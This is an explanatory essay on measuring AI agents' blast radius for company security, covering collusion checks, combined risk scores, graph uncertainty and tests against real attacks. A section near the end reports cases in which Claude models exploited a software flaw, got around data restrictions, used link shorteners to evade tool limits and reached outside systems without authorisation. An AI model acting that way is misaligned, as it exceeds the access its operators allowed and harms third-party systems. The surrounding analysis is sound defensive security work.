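In Parisel's example, one agent can write to a wire-transfer system and to a queue of signing authorisations. Both systems are in Finance, and with a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75 the agent's direct radius is 1.75/32, or about 0.055. A second agent reads that queue and also reads a release manifest in Engineering. Finance and Engineering meet one level higher in the tree, so the first agent's effective radius is 1.75/8, or about 0.219. This is four times its direct radius, although it has no new permissions. The calculation assumes the worst case, since the second agent might ignore what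 the first one writes.

Parisel then checks for three patterns under the name of collusion:

- One agent can approve access to something that a second agent uses, and can influence the second agent.
- An agent that uses a resource can influence the agent that approves access to it.
- An agent's influence connects two areas that company policy keeps apart.

The agents don't have to intend any of this. In the example, the signing queue can authorise access to the release manifest, so the two agents match the first pattern. Both have an effective radius well below the company's limit of 0.5, so each would pass if checked alone.

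However, the distance threshold can hide the payment problem. Parisel's example sets it at 0.219, the distance between Finance and Engineering. If P and Q have permissions only within Finance, the distance between them is at most 2/32, or about 0.06. This is below the threshold, so the model records no influence between them and never tests them for collusion, even though Q approves what P proposes. Lowering the threshold to zero would include every pair that shares a file or exchanges messages, but there would be many more pairs to review. It would still miss a thief who steals the credentials of two agents that have no contact with each other.

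Parisel proves the ultrametric property and also proves that lowering the threshold or adding agents to a group never removes a collusion finding. The rise from 0.055 to 0.219 and the collusion cases are only illustrations from an invented company. Parisel didn't test whether the findings match real incidents or the judgement of security staff.

The paper also leaves open whether individual radii set an upper limit on the radius of a group. Without further assumptions, they don't. An agent with one permission in Technology and another with one in Business each have a radius of zero, but their combined permissions are at least 0.5 apart. Weighted scores have the same problem, since P and Q each score 0 whether the payment system's weight is 8 or 8,000.

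## Combined scores, errors in the graph and tests against real attacks

A security team may have several numbers for each agent: how much it can reach, how sensitive those resources are, how many steps it takes to reach them and how likely an attack is. Some products and papers combine such numbers into one score. A single score makes agents easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how the numbers were combined, which users may never see.

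### What goes into the scores

agent-bom's *Blast Radius* describes a score from 0 to 10 in agent-bom, an open-source scanner for companies that run AI agents. The scanner scores known software flaws, not agents. It starts from a flaw and finds the software package that contains it, the servers that use the package to supply agents with tools, the agents that connect to those servers, and the credentials and tools within those agents' reach. The score has six inputs:

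- the flaw's severity under CVSS, a standard rating out of 10
- the estimated probability that attackers will exploit it
- whether CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists it as a flaw that attackers have already exploited
- the number of affected agents
- the number of exposed credentials
- the scope of the tools an attacker could use

The documentation doesn't state or justify the weights, so a user can't tell from it how many exposed credentials would offset a one-point difference in severity. Counting credentials also treats them as equal. In the example company, the support agent's own credential opens only the tickets and the identity administrator's opens everything, but each would add one to the count.

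PlainID's *Agent Blast-Radius Simulator* scores a single agent from 0 to 100. It assigns a sensitivity weight to each of 14 things an agent might reach or receive, such as customer records, a payments service and outside text. The simulator combines the weights of those within reach, applies multipliers for the agent's access scope and identity type, and converts the result to the 0–100 scale. In one sample setup, the agent reaches 12 of the 14 and scores 54, which PlainID labels "Severe".

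The same screen estimates the cost of a breach at about $3.2 million. The simulator starts from IBM's average for breaches that involve credentials and adjusts it for the blast-radius score, the sensitivity of the data and the likelihood of a leak, which depends on the type of identity. Sensitivity and identity type already affect the score, so the estimate counts both twice. PlainID says the weights come from common business patterns and published benchmarks, but doesn't show how it derived them. It also says the simulator is not an audit. PlainID sells the four controls that users can switch on to lower the score.

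Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, avoid weights by taking a maximum. Their formula scores one proposed action at a time:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, cascade impact scope)

Confidentiality is the sensitivity of the data involved, and irreversibility is how hard the action is to undo. Cascade impact scope is the action's blast radius, which is low if the effects stay within one user's session and high if they could spread across a company's systems.

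This risk figure leaves out likelihood. Shi and colleagues add something close to it by dividing a trust score by the risk and blocking the action if the ratio is too low. In one of their cases, a phone assistant tapped the screen at superhuman speed to buy tickets, which led payment and messaging apps to freeze users' accounts. The values they assign give a trust score of 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a risk of 0.9, so the ratio is 0.2, well below their suggested minimum of 1.0.

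Taking the maximum still requires somebody to decide how hard an action must be to undo before it is as bad as a leak of medical records. An action that leaks secrets and is also irreversible may score no higher than one that only leaks them. Shi and colleagues list benchmarks that could measure several of their terms, including irreversibility, but none for scope.

### When the weights decide the ranking

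Suppose agent X can reach four of a company's five resources and needs four steps to get to the nearest one. Agent Y can reach one resource, in a single step. A simple score could combine the share of resources reached with closeness, defined as 1 divided by the number of steps to the nearest resource. X scores 0.8 for reach and 0.25 for closeness, while Y scores 0.2 and 1.

| Way of combining reach and closeness | X | Y | More dangerous |
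|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.525 | 0.600 | Y |
| Weights of 0.7 for reach and 0.3 for closeness | 0.635 | 0.440 | X |
| The larger of the two | 0.800 | 1.000 | Y |
| Multiply them | 0.200 | 0.200 | Tie |
| Equal weights, with closeness as 0.95^steps | 0.807 | 0.575 | X |

The ranking changes once reach gets more than 5/9 (about 56%) of the weight. A designer could easily choose a weight on either side of that threshold without much thought. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how closeness is measured, and it reverses in the last row, which uses a different measure.

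If X reached more than Y and was also closer, X would rank as more dangerous under any positive weights. A team can test a ranking by trying a wide range of weights and noting which pairs of agents change places.

A combined score is easier to defend when its formula follows from what it is meant to estimate. Expected blast radius multiplies a probability by a measure of harm because that gives the average loss. Both estimates may be poor, but people can debate each one separately and check it against experience. They have no similar way to check whether reach should get 50% or 70% of the weight in a weighted score.

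The practical case for a single score is still strong. A company with thousands of agents has to decide which to review first, and its directors may want one line on a chart. Automatic checks also need a threshold. For example, agent-bom can check proposed code changes and raise an alarm before anyone accepts them.

A threshold doesn't have to use a weighted total, however. The security company Tenable uses a list of conditions that a finding must meet, including an open flaw that attackers can exploit over the network and some public evidence of a threat. It then puts the finding in one of two tiers, depending on whether the affected cloud identity has administrative permissions. Tenable considered the CVSS severity score as a condition but rejected it. With a list of conditions, a reader can see why each finding qualified, which is harder with a single score such as 7.4.

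If an agent's combined score rises from 54 to 60, the team needs the separate numbers to find out whether the agent gained access to more data or just became easier to attack. A table of agents with columns for reach, path length and likelihood takes up more room, but the team can sort it by any column. If managers want a combined score too, it can be another column, with its formula at the top.

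### How far one wrong arrow moves the result

Errors in the graph carry over into even a well-designed score. If the example company's graph lacks A → M because it doesn't cover saved connections, the company measures its tier-zero exposure as 30% when it is really 90%, and the support agent appears to reach one resource instead of five.

The graph may also contain a false arrow, meaning one that shows a step an attacker can't take. If a firewall stops the deployment account from running software on the identity administrator's server, D → T is a false arrow and true exposure is 0%.

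A company that is unsure about an arrow can calculate the results with and without it. Two doubtful arrows give four possibilities:

| A → M | D → T | Exposure of tier zero | Resources A can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 90% | 5 |
| Doesn't work | Works | 30% | 1 |
| Works | Doesn't work | 0% | 4 |
| Doesn't work | Doesn't work | 0% | 1 |

The company should report exposure as 0% to 90% and the agent's reach as one to five resources. Even ranges this wide help show which arrow to test first. For exposure, it is D → T, because exposure is zero if that arrow doesn't work, whether or not the other one does. For the agent's reach, A → M matters more.

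Finding the range takes only two calculations, even though twenty doubtful arrows would give over a million combinations. Including every doubtful arrow gives the highest figure and leaving them all out gives the lowest, because adding an arrow can never reduce the number of accounts with a path to T or the number of resources an agent can reach. This shortcut doesn't work for average path length, which an extra arrow can raise or lower.

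Testing the arrows only one at a time can make the range too narrow. If M → D and B → D are both doubtful, removing either one alone leaves exposure at 80% or more, but removing both lowers it to 10%.

In *D2M*, Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020) show how much a missing fact can matter in a real network. They drew graphs of three networks from 30 days of login records, then simulated intruders who started on ordinary machines, collected credentials and tried to reach the domain controller. Each network's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of simulated attacks that succeeded.

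Freitas and colleagues didn't know which credentials each machine held, so they tried three assumptions. Under the loosest, one machine in 20 held a credential for the whole directory, and under the strictest, one in 80 did. The smallest network, which had 100 machines at Microsoft, scored 0.77 under the loose assumption, 0.80 under the middle one and 0 under the strict one. They gave the three scores equal weight and reported an overall score of 0.525, which isn't close to any of the three.

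The assumption hardly mattered in the other two networks. A Microsoft network of 2,039 machines scored about 0.005 every time, and a network of 14,813 machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory scored between 0.97 and 0.98. Finding out where the credentials really were would have been most valuable in the smallest network, but the single average of 0.525 doesn't show this.

A range covers only the uncertainties someone has identified. If nobody suspects that the support agent uses its maker's credentials, A → M won't be on the list of arrows to test.

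### Tests against attackers

Even a correct calculation on an accurate graph could poorly predict what attackers do, and there is little evidence on whether these metrics predict damage. Freitas and colleagues note that successful attacks are much rarer than failed ones, investigators usually uncover only part of what happened, and companies often keep their reports private. An intruder with a valid credential also looks like a legitimate user. Security exercises avoid some of these problems because the organisers can record what the attackers do.

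In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) tested whether 18 metrics that combine the CVSS ratings of a system's flaws could predict how long attacks took. Their data came from 34 successful attacks in an international exercise with more than 100 participants. CVSS data alone didn't accurately predict the time. Metrics that used more of the CVSS data did better, and those based only on a system's worst flaw looked less promising than those that considered all its flaws.

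That result is a reason for caution about any score that relies on a maximum, although Holm and colleagues studied software flaws rather than agents' actions. They also looked only at successful attacks, so their results can't show whether the metrics distinguish systems that are compromised from those that resist attack.

In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared the predictions of the attack-graph tool MulVAL with observed attacks. They believed no one had tested an attack-graph tool this way before. MulVAL takes a list of software flaws and network connections and works out which machines an intruder could take over. The list of flaws came from Nexpose, a commercial scanner, and MulVAL analysed 199 machines belonging to eight invented organisations.

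Two teams then attacked the machines for 48 hours in November 2012, looking for hidden secret keys. One team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from the Swedish armed forces. They used only publicly available tools and known exploits, and they gained full control of 40 machines.

| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Machines | Taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
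| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

Machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to take over were more than three times as likely to be taken over as the others. The attackers failed to take 74 machines that MulVAL had classed as possible, but this is weak evidence against the tool, because two days may not have been long enough and the teams rarely tried the routes it had found. The takeovers it missed are a worse error, because a cautious graph calculation is supposed to be reliable when it rules out a takeover, and the attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had ruled out.

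Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 wrong answers to two causes. The scanner had missed every flaw the attackers used on those machines. When the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more machines. It still failed on the other 27 because its rules gave an intruder who broke in over a network only an ordinary user's rights, when these flaws gave full control. With both errors corrected, it predicted all 40 takeovers (39 according to the paper's conclusion).

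The researchers also tried counting any access as a takeover, not just full control. MulVAL then predicted all 40 successes, but it also predicted the takeover of most of the machines that had not been compromised. A graph that marks nearly every machine as reachable will seldom miss an attack, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to protect.

The attackers got into 24 of the 40 machines through a single flaw that the scanner hadn't reported. Machines with the same flaw tend to be compromised together, so the gap between 8% and 29% could be very different in another exercise. The software was also more out of date than a normal company's, and scripts stood in for employees, opening every attachment and clicking every link.

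BloodHound draws most of its arrows from recorded permissions and logins rather than guesses about what a software flaw allows an intruder to do. MulVAL's particular mistakes may therefore not apply to it, but either kind of graph can be based on incomplete data. Neither exercise tested the share of accounts with a path to tier zero or the weighted reach of a stolen credential.

A company could test those measures directly by recording its graph and every account's score before an exercise, then comparing what the attackers reach with the predictions. The attackers should start from accounts chosen at random from across the whole range of scores. Otherwise, in a company like the example, nearly all the starting accounts would have the same score.

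### Actions outside the graph

AI agents provide a different kind of test, because they sometimes reach things that nobody meant them to reach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
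- got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

A graph of the permissions Anthropic had granted would have shown little of this, because nobody grants permission to exploit a flaw. A public web form may need no permission at all, so the harm comes from what the agent submits. The link-shortening cases matter for how companies score a steered agent, because a search that follows only what the agent's tools can do assumes that the limits on those tools work. In the example, the support agent's score of 4 holds only if its source-code tool cannot change anything.

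The people running an agent are sometimes wrong about what it is connected to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

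Attack-path graphs usually cover only the systems a company owns or rents, so they have no sensible way to weight the rest of the internet. A team scoring an agent that can browse the web should list "public websites" as a separate part of the agent's reach and leave it out of the total. This would at least remind readers that the score covers only part of what the agent could affect.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic responded by cutting off web access for all its internal tests. Removing the connection helps whether or not the model's behaviour improves, but some tests are realistic only with a live connection.

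### When teams are judged by the number

A team whose bonus or budget depends on a low exposure figure can lower the figure by closing attack paths. It can also lower it by widening the boundary of tier zero or keeping unused accounts in the total, neither of which makes the company safer.

The easiest way to lower measured exposure may be to stop looking for arrows. The example company's measured exposure falls to 30% if A → M is removed, but also if nobody records it. A chart of exposure looks the same in both cases, although agent-bom's developers warn users that incomplete evidence is not a clean result.

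Better data can also make exposure appear to rise. Suppose the team starts collecting data on agents' saved connections and discovers A → M. Measured exposure triples from 30% to 90%, although nobody has changed a permission, and the team gets a worse score for measuring more carefully. The company should therefore recalculate the earlier figure with the new data wherever it can. If A → M already existed last quarter, last quarter's exposure was also 90%.

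Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* explains how one of the company's products scores AI agents. Each type of risk found on an agent adds 100 points if it is critical, 50 if high, 25 if medium and 10 if low. A total of 150 or more makes the agent Critical, 75 to 149 High and 25 to 74 Medium. The documentation doesn't explain why a critical risk counts twice as much as a high one.

The total score for an agent that directs others is its own score plus the average of theirs. Suppose a parent agent scores 25 and has one subagent that scores 150. The parent's total is 175, or Critical. If the team adds four subagents with no detected risks, the average falls to 30 and the parent's total to 55, or Medium, even though the dangerous subagent still has the same permissions. Adding the highest subagent score instead of the average would keep the total at 175.

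The product also calculates a score for a whole platform, using an average in which a Critical agent has 64 times the weight of a Low one. Two Critical agents that score 180 each give a platform score of 180. Adding 300 Low agents that score 10 each lowers it to 60.8, which is Medium. Palo Alto Networks uses this same example in its documentation but gets 141.6, or High, because it adds the weighted scores up to 60,600 instead of 26,040. A company could lower its score this way without trying to, by adding 300 simple agents for ordinary business reasons.

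Managers can make these problems less likely by having someone outside the team set the boundary and the weights. They can also judge the team on whether particular repairs work. For example, if the team reports that it has removed D → T, a tester with the deployment account's credentials can try to run software on the identity administrator's server.

Testers could also start from a few randomly chosen accounts each quarter and look for any way to reach tier zero. If they find a route that isn't in the graph, the team should add the missing arrows, and the resulting rise in exposure shouldn't count against the team.
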